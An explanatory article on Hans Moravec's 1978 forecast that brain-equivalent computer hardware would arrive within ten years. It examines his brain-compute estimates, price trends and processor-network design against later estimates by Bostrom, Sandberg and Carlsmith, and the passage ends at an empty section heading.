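# Early hardware-based forecasts of human-level AI: Moravec's 1978 projection and what it said would become of people

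## The forecast and the computers behind it

In 1978 Hans Moravec, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford University, forecast that hardware powerful enough to match the human brain would exist within ten years, for about the 1978 price of a medium-large computer. He expected it to cost about as much as a pocket calculator fifteen years after that. The forecast opens the last section of his essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976; 1978 version). He assumed that software would keep pace, so that machines able to think as well as people would begin to appear along with the hardware. He predicted that these machines would then outclass people, that humans would become a vanishingly small part of civilisation, and that anyone who wanted to keep up would do best to move from a brain into a computer.

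A hardware-based forecast dates human-level artificial intelligence (AI) by when enough computing power will be affordable. Several scientists made such forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s, and Moravec worked his out more fully than most. Counted from 1978, his two dates fall in 1988 and 2003. No computer on sale in either year could think as well as a person. But the forecast combines claims about the brain, prices, programming and what machines would do to human society, and a missed date does not by itself show which claim was wrong.

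### Moravec and the Stanford cart

Moravec wanted to come to Stanford largely because he liked the idea of an automatic car, according to his doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980). Stanford had the cart, a four-wheeled electric platform that he described as looking like a tall card table. By his account, Stanford engineers built it in the early 1960s under a NASA contract to study how someone on Earth might steer a rover on the Moon. He began working on it in 1973, soon ran it off a ramp, and spent six months trying to repair the damage. His adviser was John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and director of Stanford's AI laboratory.

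The cart's only sensor was a television camera. A computer elsewhere in the laboratory received each picture by radio and turned it into a grid of about 256 by 256 numbers, one for the brightness of each point. The program then compared pictures taken from different positions. Near objects shift more between pictures than distant ones, so the program could calculate an object's distance from the size of its shift. It used these distances to plan a path around the obstacles and sent the cart steering commands. By 1979 the cart could complete an obstacle course in about five hours, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Hans Moravec biography*. McCarthy (1980), in a letter recommending Moravec to that university, described the program as the first to steer a vehicle past ordinary objects in this way, a goal computer scientists had set almost twenty years before.

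The forecast came from this slowness. In the essay Moravec complained that his program needed several minutes of computing for every picture. He often needed tens of pictures to judge a change to the program, which meant hours of waiting. Many of his better ideas would have made the computer another 10 or 100 times slower, stretching a test to days or weeks, though some took hardly any extra programming. He was sure, for instance, that the cart would do better if it took pictures more often than every two feet, but that would have taken too much computing time. He came to think that the machines were more of a problem than the programs, and judged them to be a hundred thousand to a million times too slow for tasks such as seeing.

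### How the essay came about

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that he first wrote up the argument in 1974, though it is not certain where. His own list of works, *Publications*, has two reports from that year. *The Cart Project* is a proposal to revive the laboratory's automatic-car project. "Locomotion, Vision and Intelligence" is the likelier place, judging by its title. The recollection needs some care because Moravec set it down thirty years later. He remembered five-dollar calculators in 1974, but the price chart in his 1978 essay has them in 1976. He also remembered a project on the scale of the Apollo Moon programme, costing a few billion dollars, but the calculation in the essay comes to about one million.

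The earliest full statement with a firm date is Moravec's *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976). Its title page is dated May 12, 1976. Moravec's list of works has May 1975, but McCarthy was writing his reactions, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), in a file dated May 29, 1976, which fits the title page better. McCarthy doubted the conclusions. "Raw Power" is a technical paper, and much of it deals with how to connect and program large numbers of small processors.

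The first version of "Today's Computers", a more popular treatment, is dated ten weeks later, July 21, 1976. Moravec merged the two in September 1977 as *Intelligent Machines*, subtitled "How to get there from here and What to do afterwards". The 1978 version of "Today's Computers" keeps the old date on its title page, although it reports a 1977 chess tournament, and its introduction is almost word for word that of *Intelligent Machines*. The five sections of the 1978 version cover the evolution of nervous systems, a comparison of brains with computers, a history of electronics prices, a design for a computer with a million processors, and the future of mankind. Moravec lists it as printed in *Analog*, volume 99, number 2, February 1979, pages 59 to 84. *Analog* was a monthly of science fiction and popular science, so the forecast was published for a general audience rather than in a research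 journal. The bibliographic website Author Wars gives the same volume and number in *Analog Science Fiction/Science Fact, February 1979*.

Moravec's estimate stayed at ten years through all these versions. By his own account, he had already thought of ten years in 1974. In May 1976 he wrote that electronics could close the gap between computers and brains in a decade, and he gave the same figure in 1977 and 1978. If he had been reading a date off a steady price curve, the wait should have shortened by a year with every year that passed. The ten years is better taken as a round number, and he treated it that way himself, calling his arithmetic crude.

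### What programs could do, and on what machines

Moravec's case rested on his assessment of the state of AI, and he was fairly generous about its successes. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could occasionally beat champions. Chess programs played at the level of a good amateur, and in 1977 one from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open against players ranked below master. It ran on a computer about twenty times as fast as those used by earlier chess programs, which suited his argument. A program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which he called Macsyma in 1977 and Mathlab in 1978, manipulated algebraic formulas and did calculus better in many ways than most people with experience in those fields. Other programs could follow typed English with a restricted grammar, or obey spoken commands from a vocabulary of a hundred words. His examples from computer vision were more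 modest, such as a program that could decide whether there was a screw at the end of a shaft.

Many researchers at the time were struck by the pattern in this list. Computers did best at what educated adults find hard and worst at things everyone does without effort, such as seeing, hearing and using common sense. Moravec's explanation was that evolution has given people a great deal of specialised nervous tissue for seeing and almost none for algebra, so a slow computer can compete with them at algebra but has no chance at vision.

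A computer's speed can be measured in operations per second, where an operation is a single elementary step, such as adding two numbers. For computers that carry out a list of instructions one after another, engineers used MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. The measure is rough, because an instruction on one machine may do more work than an instruction on another, but the differences in speed that concerned Moravec were so large that this hardly mattered.

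Moravec used the PDP-10, made by Digital Equipment Corporation, as his standard of comparison. It had become the usual computer in AI laboratories because it was designed for time sharing, which lets several people use one machine at once, and suited the field's unusual programming languages. He meant the KA-10 model, which executed about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) and had cost about half a million dollars when new. The largest scientific computers ran about a hundred times faster and sold for around ten million dollars.

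Estimating when a laboratory can afford a machine of a given speed requires price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, expressed it as MIPS per $1,000 of computer, which was about 0.002 for a new KA-10. Price-performance can improve a great deal without programs running faster. As Moravec remembered it, AI researchers worked at about one MIPS from the 1970s until around 1990, while the price of a machine of that speed fell from a million dollars to tens of thousands by the mid-1980s, and the money saved went into more machines rather than faster ones.

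Moore's law describes a related but narrower trend. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years. Smaller components are cheaper and switch faster, so price-performance tends to rise with the count, though not at exactly the same rate. Moravec did not use the name "Moore's law" in 1978 and argued from the falling price of a single transistor. In 2003, in *Communications of the ACM*, he called his own curve of MIPS per thousand dollars a "Moore's Law-type progression".

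### The form of the argument

With these units in hand, every hardware-based forecast runs through the same four steps:

1. Estimate how many operations per second a computer would need in order to do the work of a brain.
2. Measure how many operations per second present computers perform, and at what price.
3. Project price-performance forward to the year in which a chosen sum of money buys the speed the brain estimate calls for.
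4. Assume that software keeps pace, so that by that year someone has written the programs.

The first three amount to a short formula. Let *B* be the speed the brain estimate calls for, *P* the speed that one dollar buys today, *M* the number of dollars someone is prepared to spend, and *g* the factor by which price-performance grows each year. The number of years to wait is then

*T* = log(*B* / (*P* × *M*)) / log *g*.

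If the affordable computer is a thousand times too slow and price-performance doubles every year, the wait is ten years, or twenty if it doubles every two years. Because the wait depends on the logarithm of the shortfall, even a large error in estimating the brain's computing power changes the date little. With yearly doubling, an estimate ten times too low makes the forecast little more than three years too early. An error in the growth rate matters more because it lengthens or shortens the whole wait. The date also depends on the budget, so Moravec gave two dates, one for when an institution could buy the hardware for the price of a medium-large computer and one for when anybody could buy it for the price of a calculator.

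The formula has no term for software. Moravec was open about this, introducing his assumption about software with the words "Suppose further" and giving one reason for it in parentheses, that big computers are a great help in programming. His conclusion depends on that assumption, because the arithmetic dates only hardware equivalence, the point at which a computer has as much computing power as a brain is estimated to have. People care about human-level ability, the point at which machines do what people do as well as people do it. A computer that reached hardware equivalence without a suitable program would still be nowhere near human-level ability.

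Moravec uses "human equivalence" in two senses. When he calculates that a million small computers "should permit human equivalence", he means processing power. When he writes a few pages later that human equivalence comes down to the price of a pocket calculator, he means machines that can out-think people. His later writing is more careful in places. The title question of Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) is about hardware, and so is the prediction in its abstract that cheap machines with the required power and memory would be available in the 2020s. But even an estimate of hardware alone depends on an assumption about programs. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, rated animals and machines by the smallest general-purpose computer needed to mimic their behaviour, and how small that computer could be depends on how good its program is.

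The algebra program on Moravec's list already outdid most experienced people at calculus, on hardware that he estimated to be about a million times weaker than a brain. A good method had made up for the missing power on this single, well-understood task. Moravec claimed that seeing, hearing and common sense could not be achieved with so little computing power, and to support that claim he needed a figure for how much computing a brain does.

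## How the brain's computing power was estimated

Moravec estimated in two ways that a brain was a million times as powerful as a PDP-10. He calculated how long a computer would take to do the processing that the human visual system does in a second, and he compared the number of different states that a brain and a computer could move to in a given time. His 1976 paper gives both calculations with their intermediate steps, and the 1978 essay repeats them more briefly.

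### The estimate from vision

The retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, begins to process a picture before the optic nerve carries it to the brain. Physiologists had studied a few animals closely enough to know roughly how this works. Groups of neurons compare the light at neighbouring points to pick out edges, curves and movement. Robot vision programs did similar things, so Moravec could time a computer doing work like the retina's.

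The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so Moravec treated each picture as a million pixels. He assumed the eye handles ten pictures a second. By his figures, the visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that receives the signals, is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, so he inferred that it performs a thousand operations on each picture. That makes 10,000 operations a second, each covering a million pixels.

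For the computer's side of the comparison, Moravec chose a filter that subtracts from each point the average brightness of its surroundings, so that edges stand out. He reported in the 1976 paper that a tightly hand-written version took a PDP-10 at least ten seconds on a picture of 256 by 256 points. That is a sixteenth of a million points, so a full million would take 160 seconds, if the machine had room to store the picture. The computer would need 1.6 million seconds for 10,000 such operations, which the visual system does in one second, so the visual system was 1.6 million times faster.

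Moravec then lowered his estimate by a factor of ten, because a program can skip operations on parts of a picture where they are not needed. This left 160,000 PDP-10s, which he rounded down to 100,000.

The thousand operations are the weakest part of this calculation. Moravec knew something about the layers near the retina and assumed that every further layer, up through the cortex, does as much computing. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave estimates of this type less weight than others, partly because what the visual cortex does is uncertain. The allowance of ten is also a guess, and it accounts for most of the width of Moravec's range, which runs from a hundred thousand to a million.

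The vision estimate also covers only part of the brain. In a chart in the essay, Moravec put human vision at about a tenth of the whole brain's power, so 100,000 PDP-10s for vision become a million for the brain, the figure he wanted to confirm. The one-tenth proportion does not come from the vision calculation.

### The estimate from information

The other calculation needed a measure that applies to nervous systems and computers alike. A stationary rock does little computing, Moravec reasoned, because anyone can predict what it will do next, while things that compute a great deal change in complicated and unexpected ways. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, measures this unpredictability in bits. A choice between two equally likely outcomes is worth one bit, a choice between four is worth two, and a choice between *N* is worth log₂ *N*. If a system can move from its present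 state to any of *N* equally likely next states, and the move takes *t* seconds, its compute power (CP) is

CP = log₂ *N* / *t*

in bits per second. The 1976 paper also has a general formula for next states that are not equally likely, and with the same number of states it gives a lower CP.

In one microsecond, a KA-10 could execute one of 2⁵ instructions, using one of 2⁴ accumulators (storage places inside the processor) and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That makes 2²⁷ combinations, or 27 bits per microsecond, which is 27 million bits a second. However, many sequences of instructions have the same result, often because the order of the steps does not matter. To correct for this, Moravec assumed that the order never matters. The million instructions executed in one second can be arranged in 1,000,000! orders (the product of all the whole numbers up to a million), and the base-2 logarithm of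 that number is about 18.5 million. Subtracting this from 27 million leaves 8.5 million bits a second. Disks would add less than a million more, and he settled on ten million as the maximum for a typical AI laboratory's computer.

Few researchers had close to that much computing power to themselves. According to the same paper, time sharing left each user about a million bits a second. Writing in a moderately efficient high-level language reduced that by another factor of ten. Running the program under an interpreter, which translates each statement as it goes, could reduce it to 10,000.

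Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each of which either fires or doesn't in any given millisecond. Forty billion on-off switches have 2 to the power of 40 billion possible combinations, and the base-2 logarithm of that number gives 40 billion bits. A new combination every millisecond makes 40 trillion bits a second. This is 4.7 million times the reduced figure for the KA-10 and 1.5 million times the unreduced one. Moravec gave the ratio as "about a million times".

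### How well the assumptions hold

Moravec called his assumptions about the brain "not unassailable", and the number of neurons is the easiest to check. He used 40 billion in his calculation, although he had written earlier in the essay that near-human intelligence requires a nervous system of a hundred billion neurons. A modern count that Carlsmith cites found 86 billion neurons in the adult male brain, give or take 8 billion. Using that number would roughly double Moravec's figure for the brain's computing power, which is a small change in an estimate of this kind.

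Treating a neuron as a switch affects the estimate far more. A neuron receives signals through thousands of connections that differ in strength and change with experience. Moravec did not count these connections. Carlsmith compared several mathematical models of when a neuron fires, and calculated how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), such as additions and multiplications, each would need for a brain of 100 billion neurons. Simple units like those in artificial neural networks, updated every ten milliseconds, would need 10¹³ FLOP/s. A model by Eugene Izhikevich that reproduces many firing patterns would need about 10¹⁵, and the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, about 10¹⁷. Simulating every neuron with an artificial network built to reproduce a much more detailed neuron model would take about 10²¹.

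Neuroscientists disagree about which of these models is good enough. Carlsmith guessed that the Hodgkin-Huxley model has more detail than the brain's tasks require. He also considered signals other than the standard ones between neurons, such as slowly spreading chemicals and the activity of glia, the brain's other cells. These affect behaviour, but he thought most were too slow, too imprecise or too rare to add much to the total. This partly supports another of Moravec's assumptions, that the brain's processing power lies in its neurons and their connections and not in chemical codes.

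Moravec's figure also requires every combination of firing and silent neurons to be equally likely. Each neuron would then fire independently of its neighbours and in half of all milliseconds, or 500 times a second. Carlsmith reproduces an energy budget for the brain's grey matter that uses an average of four firings a second. A neuron firing at that rate is nearly always silent and therefore easy to predict, so by the general formula in Moravec's 1976 paper it generates only about 0.04 bits a millisecond instead of one. This lowers the brain's total from 40 trillion bits a second to about 1.5 trillion, or about 180,000 KA-10s.

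Neurons that fire together reduce the total further. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that large pools of neurons often have to fire in step for their signal to stand out from noise, which he took as a sign of great redundancy in the brain. Moravec had subtracted two-thirds of the computer's score because different instructions can lead to the same result, but he subtracted nothing from the brain's score.

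Moravec justified this by saying that he was counting all the ways evolution might have wired the neurons, just as he counted all the programs someone might write for a computer. That makes the comparison more even, but it also means that neither number describes a brain or a program at work. A computer running one known program on known data is completely predictable, so the formula gives it a CP of zero, however useful the program is.

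Moravec argued that nervous systems waste little. He wrote that the parts biologists had mapped were efficient and clever, including much of the brain of the sea slug *Aplysia*, the circuit that controls a locust's flight, and the early stages of vision in some vertebrates. He added that natural selection should remove surplus neurons because they use energy. This evidence comes from small circuits with known functions. Carlsmith reported that the functions of most circuits in a large brain are unknown, so nobody can say how efficiently the circuits perform them. By 2020, no simulation of even the worm *C. elegans* behaved like the real animal in a wide range of situations, although the worm has 302 neurons and its wiring map had been available since 1986.

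CP is also a doubtful measure of useful computation. A source of random noise computes nothing, but because its output is completely unpredictable, it gets the highest score its speed allows. The score also depends on the observer. Moravec's example was a display that flashes 1, 2, 3, 4, which is predictable to an adult but may be informative to a young child. In his chart, a living sponge, which has no neurons, has about a hundred times the compute power of a pocket calculator, and a Cray supercomputer is roughly level with a bee.

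Moravec himself raised the most damaging objection to his estimate. He had measured the brain by its parts, counting every neuron as an independent switch, but had measured the computer by its instructions, each of which takes a great many switches to carry out. He calculated that if the KA-10's components were rewired for each new task, its 100,000 devices could each change state in 100 billionths of a second, giving 10¹² bits a second. The brain would then be ahead by a factor of 40 instead of several million. The same problem affected his vision estimate. He thought the parts of far fewer PDP-10s would be enough if they were rebuilt for the job, and in 1978 he added "perhaps only one!"

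By this measure, about 400,000 ordinary logic gates of the 1970s, all switching at full speed, would equal a brain. Moravec likewise thought it likely that a million gates of a newer type, with a trillion bits of slower storage, could behave like a human nervous system if connected in the right way. But he did not expect anyone to be able to design such a machine within the next few years, and he preferred general-purpose computers because they are much easier to program. That preference accounts for part of his factor of a million.

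### From bits to operations

Moravec's later estimates are in operations per second, so they can't be compared directly with the 1978 figure of 40 trillion bits. CP measures how many alternatives a system has at each step, whereas a count of operations measures how many steps it carries out. A KA-10 with a thousand times more memory would score about 37 bits per instruction instead of 27, because each instruction could refer to more places, but it would not add numbers any faster. There is no settled conversion for neurons either. One on-off neuron produces at most one bit a millisecond, but by the figures Carlsmith uses, simulating it for that millisecond takes 13 floating-point operations with Izhikevich's model and 1,200 with the Hodgkin-Huxley model.

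Moravec's early estimate of the brain's computing power can be converted to instructions per second only through the KA-10. He equated the brain with about a million of these machines, each executing a million instructions a second, which gives about 10¹² instructions a second. This agrees with his 2004 recollection that in 1974 he had compared the number of switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits and arrived at roughly a trillion operations a second. He recalled that AI researchers thought the figure horribly pessimistic, since their computers were a million times slower.

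In the 1980s Moravec dropped the information measure and again based his estimate on the eye. For his book *Mind Children* (1988), he compared the retina's detection of edges and movement with similar steps in robot vision, and found that a computer would need a billion operations a second to match the retina. He extrapolated from this to ten trillion (10¹³) operations a second for the whole brain. In *The Universal Robot*, he equated the retina's figure with the power of one Cray-2, then a leading supercomputer, and the brain's with the power of ten thousand.

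Moravec's 1998 paper gives the fullest account of the retina calculation. He wrote that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point of a picture. The retina sends the brain about a million such detections for each picture and handles about ten pictures a second. Multiplying the three numbers gives a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. He put the brain's volume at 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times the retina's, so his estimate for the whole brain was 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

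Moravec's estimate for the retina had hardly changed since the 1970s. His 1976 filter took 160 seconds to process a million pixels on a one-MIPS machine, or 160 instructions per pixel. At ten pictures a second, one operation across the whole picture would require 1,600 MIPS. However, he changed how he scaled from the retina to the rest of the brain. He explained in 2004 that in 1988 he had multiplied by the number of neurons, but in the 1990s he switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

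The neuron counts Moravec published in 1998 do not reproduce his 1988 estimate of 10¹³ operations a second for the brain. With 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, the ratio is 1,000, which gives 10¹² operations a second. He either used different counts in 1988 or left something out when he later described the method.

Scaling by volume gives the average brain neuron a hundred times as much computing as a retinal one. A billion instructions a second shared among the retina's 100 million neurons is ten a second for each, while Moravec arrived at 1,000 a second for each neuron in the brain as a whole. The only reason he gave for scaling this way is that the average brain neuron is bigger. The volumes are also imprecise. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, but a piece of tissue exactly that size would fit into the brain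 30,000 times, not 100,000.

Moravec acknowledged that 1,000 instructions per second are probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send out 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second. His estimate was for very efficient programs that reproduce the combined behavior of a thousand neurons without simulating each one. Such programs existed for the retina, but nobody knew what they would have to compute for most of the brain.

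Moravec checked his 1998 estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to three million MIPS on a general-purpose computer, about a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no separate measurement of how much of a brain can work on chess. His 1988 estimate would have implied about a third, and an estimate ten times higher than the 1998 one would have implied a three-hundredth. Neither fraction is obviously absurd, so the match does little to show which estimate is right.

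Moravec also compared the brain's memory with that of computers. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte per MIPS, which was the usual ratio in computers. The match depends on his figure of one byte per synapse, which he assumed ("lets say").

### What other people estimated

Bostrom started from synapses instead of the retina. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second through each synapse, and five bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits per second, which he called 10¹⁷ operations per second. This estimate also treats bits as operations without a conversion, although leaving out the factor of five would lower the result only to 5 × 10¹⁶.

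Bostrom regarded 10¹⁷ as close to an upper limit for a simulation that follows every neuron, and used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the lower figure. The upper figure is a thousand times the lower one, which corresponds to how much computation an efficient program could save by treating a thousand neurons as a unit. Bostrom defended extrapolating from the retina to the cortex. He expected the retina to be, if anything, the more efficient of the two, because detecting edges is a basic task that evolution has had more opportunity to perfect. In that case the retina would give too high a figure for the rest of the brain. Carlsmith, however, counted the differences between the retina and the rest of the brain as a reason to trust the method less.

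Ten years later, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, examined what it would take to copy a particular brain in a computer. This is harder than matching what a brain can do, because a copy may have to include details that a different design could omit. They therefore made a separate estimate for each level of detail. Their estimate for a network of spiking neurons was 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, according to *Brain performance in FLOPS* by AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI. Including the electrical behaviour of the cells raised this to 10²², and including their chemistry raised it to 10²⁵. An earlier version of the AI Impacts survey (2015) noted that participants in the workshop behind the study considered these three levels the most plausible. The participants were interested in brain emulation, so neuroscientists in general may not share their view.

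Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, used a method closer to Moravec's. He compared AI systems that perform a single narrow task with the parts of the brain that do similar work. According to AI Impacts, he concluded from several such comparisons that a computer with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity.

Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods. He gave most weight to modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do, and found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He gave less weight to Moravec's method, which scales up from a part of the brain whose function computers can already imitate. He took estimates from the visual cortex as weak evidence that the range was not much too low. Some recent neural-network models of the retina gave higher numbers, but he trusted these even less. He only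 briefly discussed a method based on how much information the brain's parts exchange.

His remaining method calculates an upper limit on the brain's computing power from the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information and the energy a brain consumes. Moravec had already used similar numbers in 1976 and 1978 to compare the efficiency of brains and computers. He assumed that a brain runs on 40 watts, which by his figure for the energy needed per bit is enough for at most about 10²² bits a second.

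Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. He stressed that he was not a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists had reached no consensus. His central figure is ten times Moravec's last estimate, made in 1998, and a thousand times Moravec's first, made in 1974. The 1998 estimate falls within Carlsmith's range, and the 1974 estimate falls just below it.

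Researchers have since reassessed brain emulation, for the first time on this scale in almost twenty years. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, scientists now expect that emulating a human brain will be possible, but probably not for a few decades. They are currently trying to reproduce the brain functions of smaller animals. Success with one of these would give researchers the first complete working nervous system in a computer on which to base their estimates. They could measure how much computing power it needs and then try to reduce that amount.

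### What an error costs in years

In 1978 Moravec estimated that the price of electronics fell tenfold every five years over the long run. On that trend, a tenfold error in the brain estimate would shift the forecast by five years. He expected prices to fall by a factor of 100 in the five years after 1978, and at that pace the same error would shift it by two and a half years. Bostrom, who assumed that computing power doubles every 12 to 18 months, put the shift at three to five years.

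The table applies two of these rates to the estimates to show how much later hardware equivalence would arrive, on the same budget, than if 10¹² operations a second were enough. It treats instructions and floating-point operations as equal, which is good enough for differences of this size.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Delay at tenfold growth every five years | Delay at yearly doubling |
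|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10¹² | none | none |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | 5 years | 3 years |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 10 years | 7 years |
| Carlsmith, central figure | 10¹⁵ | 15 years | 10 years |
| Bostrom, upper figure | 10¹⁷ | 25 years | 17 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 30 years | 20 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 10²⁵ | 65 years | 43 years |

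An error of a factor of ten matters little in a forecast that covers several decades, but it accounts for five of the ten years that Moravec predicted in 1978. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, the estimate behind that prediction was a thousand times too low, and this error alone would mean the hardware arrived ten to fifteen years later than predicted.

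## From falling prices to a ten-year date

Moravec estimated that matching a brain would take the computing power of a million PDP-10s. He extended the trend in electronics prices since 1950 to estimate how soon that much power would cost about a million dollars.

### The price of a transistor

A transistor is an electronic switch, the basic component of a computer's processor, so Moravec used its price as a guide to the price of computing. The table gives the prices he marked on his chart. The last column shows how many years a tenfold fall would take at the pace of each interval.

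| Year | Price of one transistor | Years per tenfold fall since the previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | $100 | – |
| 1957 | $10 | 6.0 |
| 1960 | $1 | 3.0 |
| 1965 | 8 cents | 4.6 |
| 1976 | 0.05 cents | 5.0 |

The 1965 price is for a transistor on a chip, and the 1976 price is for one inside a five-dollar pocket calculator. Over the 25 years the price fell by a factor of 200,000, or tenfold every 4.7 years. Moravec rounded this to a steady tenfold fall every five years, or a halving every 18 months. He said this rate holds if gains in speed and reliability are counted, but the prices on his chart fall this steeply without them.

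He also expected processor prices to fall much faster than usual for a time. When a component becomes cheap enough for a mass market, he argued, competition and large-scale production can cut its price a hundredfold in five years. He thought this had happened with transistor radios in the early 1960s and was happening again with calculators and digital watches. Processors were next, he believed, because manufacturers had begun to put them into stoves, washing machines and sewing machines, and would soon put them into cars. Cheap processors had more uses than radios or calculators, so he expected their "explosion" to be more pronounced.

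None of the prices marked on his chart falls that fast. The price of a transistor fell fastest from 1957 to 1960, at a rate that would come to a factor of 46 over five years. The price of computer memory fell at the same rate from 1972 to 1975, from one cent to a tenth of a cent per bit. The price of a simple calculator fell from $200 in 1970 to $5 in 1976, a factor of 40 in six years. The long-run trend already includes these booms and the slower years between them, so a forecast that adds a boom to the trend needs one bigger than those of the past.

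### Ten years for a thousandfold fall

Moravec started with the LSI-11, a small processor from the manufacturer of the PDP-10. In large quantities, it cost under $500 with a little memory, and another $500 would add a useful amount more. He judged the resulting $1,000 computer to be "somewhat less powerful than the KA-10" and estimated that a million of them should equal a brain.

A million such computers would have cost a billion dollars, so by Moravec's figures a government willing to spend that much could have bought human-equivalent hardware in 1978. This may be where the few billion dollars in his 2004 recollection came from. A million dollars would have bought only a thousand computers, so prices had to fall a thousandfold for that sum to be enough.

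The formula for the waiting time gives the same result. The brain estimate *B* is 10¹² instructions a second. A dollar buys *P* = 1,000 instructions a second, and the budget *M* is a million dollars, so *B* / (*P* × *M*) is 1,000. With prices falling tenfold every five years,

*T* = log 1,000 / log 10^(1/5) = 3 / 0.2 = 15 years,

which gives 1993. Moravec instead expected a hundredfold fall in the first five years, because of the surge, and the usual tenfold fall in the next five. Together these make a thousandfold in ten years, so his date was 1988. The surge accounts for the whole difference of five years.

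The choice of the LSI-11 shortened his forecast even more. McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003*, a table of computer prices and speeds, lists the KA-10 under 1968 at $500,000. If the LSI-11 machine was nearly as fast, the same computing power had become almost 500 times cheaper by 1976, when Moravec first quoted the price of $1,000. By his own trend, the price should have fallen only fortyfold in those eight years, to about $12,500. Either small computers had become far cheaper than the trend predicted, or the LSI-11 was much slower than he thought. He also left its price unchanged in the 1978 version, although by his trend it should have fallen to about $400 by then.

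Moravec's second date, for brain-like power at the price of a pocket calculator, is fifteen years after his first and requires the fall in prices to accelerate further. On the long-run trend of a tenfold fall every five years, a million-dollar machine would cost $1,000 after fifteen years. A simple calculator cost that much in 1966 but only $5 by 1976. Reaching $5 would take more than 26 years on the long-run trend, and nearly 18 even if prices halved every year. Moravec expected electronics to keep getting cheaper partly because robots would provide cheaper and better labour. His second date therefore depends on the intelligent machines he predicted for the first, which means it depends on his assumption about software as well as on the price of chips.

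### Connecting a million processors

Moravec wrote that a roomful of isolated small computers would probably be of little use for his purposes. Such computers can work on many separate problems at once, but a robot has to solve one problem quickly, and the processors working on different parts of it need each other's results. In his example, one group of processors handles a picture much as the retina does, another works out the geometry of the scene, and others reason about what is in it.

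One solution is to let all the processors share one memory. Moravec considered this in 1976 and called it the most flexible arrangement, but the memory would need between a thousand and a million separate connections and would cost far more than the processors. Wiring each processor directly to every other is no better, since a million processors would need about 500 billion connections.

He chose to send messages through a sorting network, adapting a design that K. E. Batcher had published in 1968. Its basic element has two inputs and two outputs. Two numbers enter one bit at a time, starting with the most significant, and pass through unchanged until they differ. At that point the element connects the number with the 0 to the "smaller" output and the number with the 1 to the "larger" output, and it keeps this setting until both have passed. Enough of these elements, connected in the right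 pattern, can sort a list of any length. By Moravec's formula, a network that sorts *N* numbers needs

*N* × log₂ *N* × (log₂ *N* + 1) / 4

elements. The cost per processor therefore grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the number of processors. With 1,024 processors, one such sorter takes 27.5 elements for each of them. With about a million it takes 105, less than four times as many, although the machine is a thousand times larger.

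To deliver messages by sorting them, the network works as follows:

1. All the processors send a message at the same moment. Each message starts with the number of the processor it is meant for, followed by a priority.
2. A sorter arranges the messages by destination, with the most urgent one for each destination first.
3. The network adds one blank message for every destination, placing it at the head of that destination's group.
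4. If a real message follows a blank, the network swaps their contents, so that the blank now carries the most urgent message.
5. A second sorter sends the blanks on to their destinations and returns the original messages to their senders. A sender whose message got through receives empty contents. Any other sender gets its own message back and can try again.

In the 1976 paper, Moravec estimated that the full network would need about four chips per processor for a thousand processors and about thirteen for a million. At the faster of his two data rates, a message would take one microsecond to cross the smaller network and three to cross the larger. A KA-10 executed one instruction in a microsecond, so processors could exchange results almost as fast as they produced them. The 1978 essay gives the time as one microsecond and doesn't mention that it would be three with a million processors.

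The network could also imitate other ways of connecting processors, and several people could use different parts of the machine at once. Moravec sketched versions of two existing programming languages that would let a programmer mark steps to run at the same time on different processors. In his version of Lisp, the main language of AI research, a processor evaluating a function of three arguments would pass each argument to another processor and combine the answers. A few broken processors would do no harm, because the others could ignore them, but a fault in the network would usually stop the whole machine.

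Moravec expected the network to cost no more than the processors, even with a million of them, but his million-dollar budget covers only processors and memory. If the network cost another million dollars, the machine would become affordable about 18 months later on his long-run trend. He did not think anyone would have to build the largest version, since a thousand processors would be enough if each was fast enough.

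### How fast prices fell

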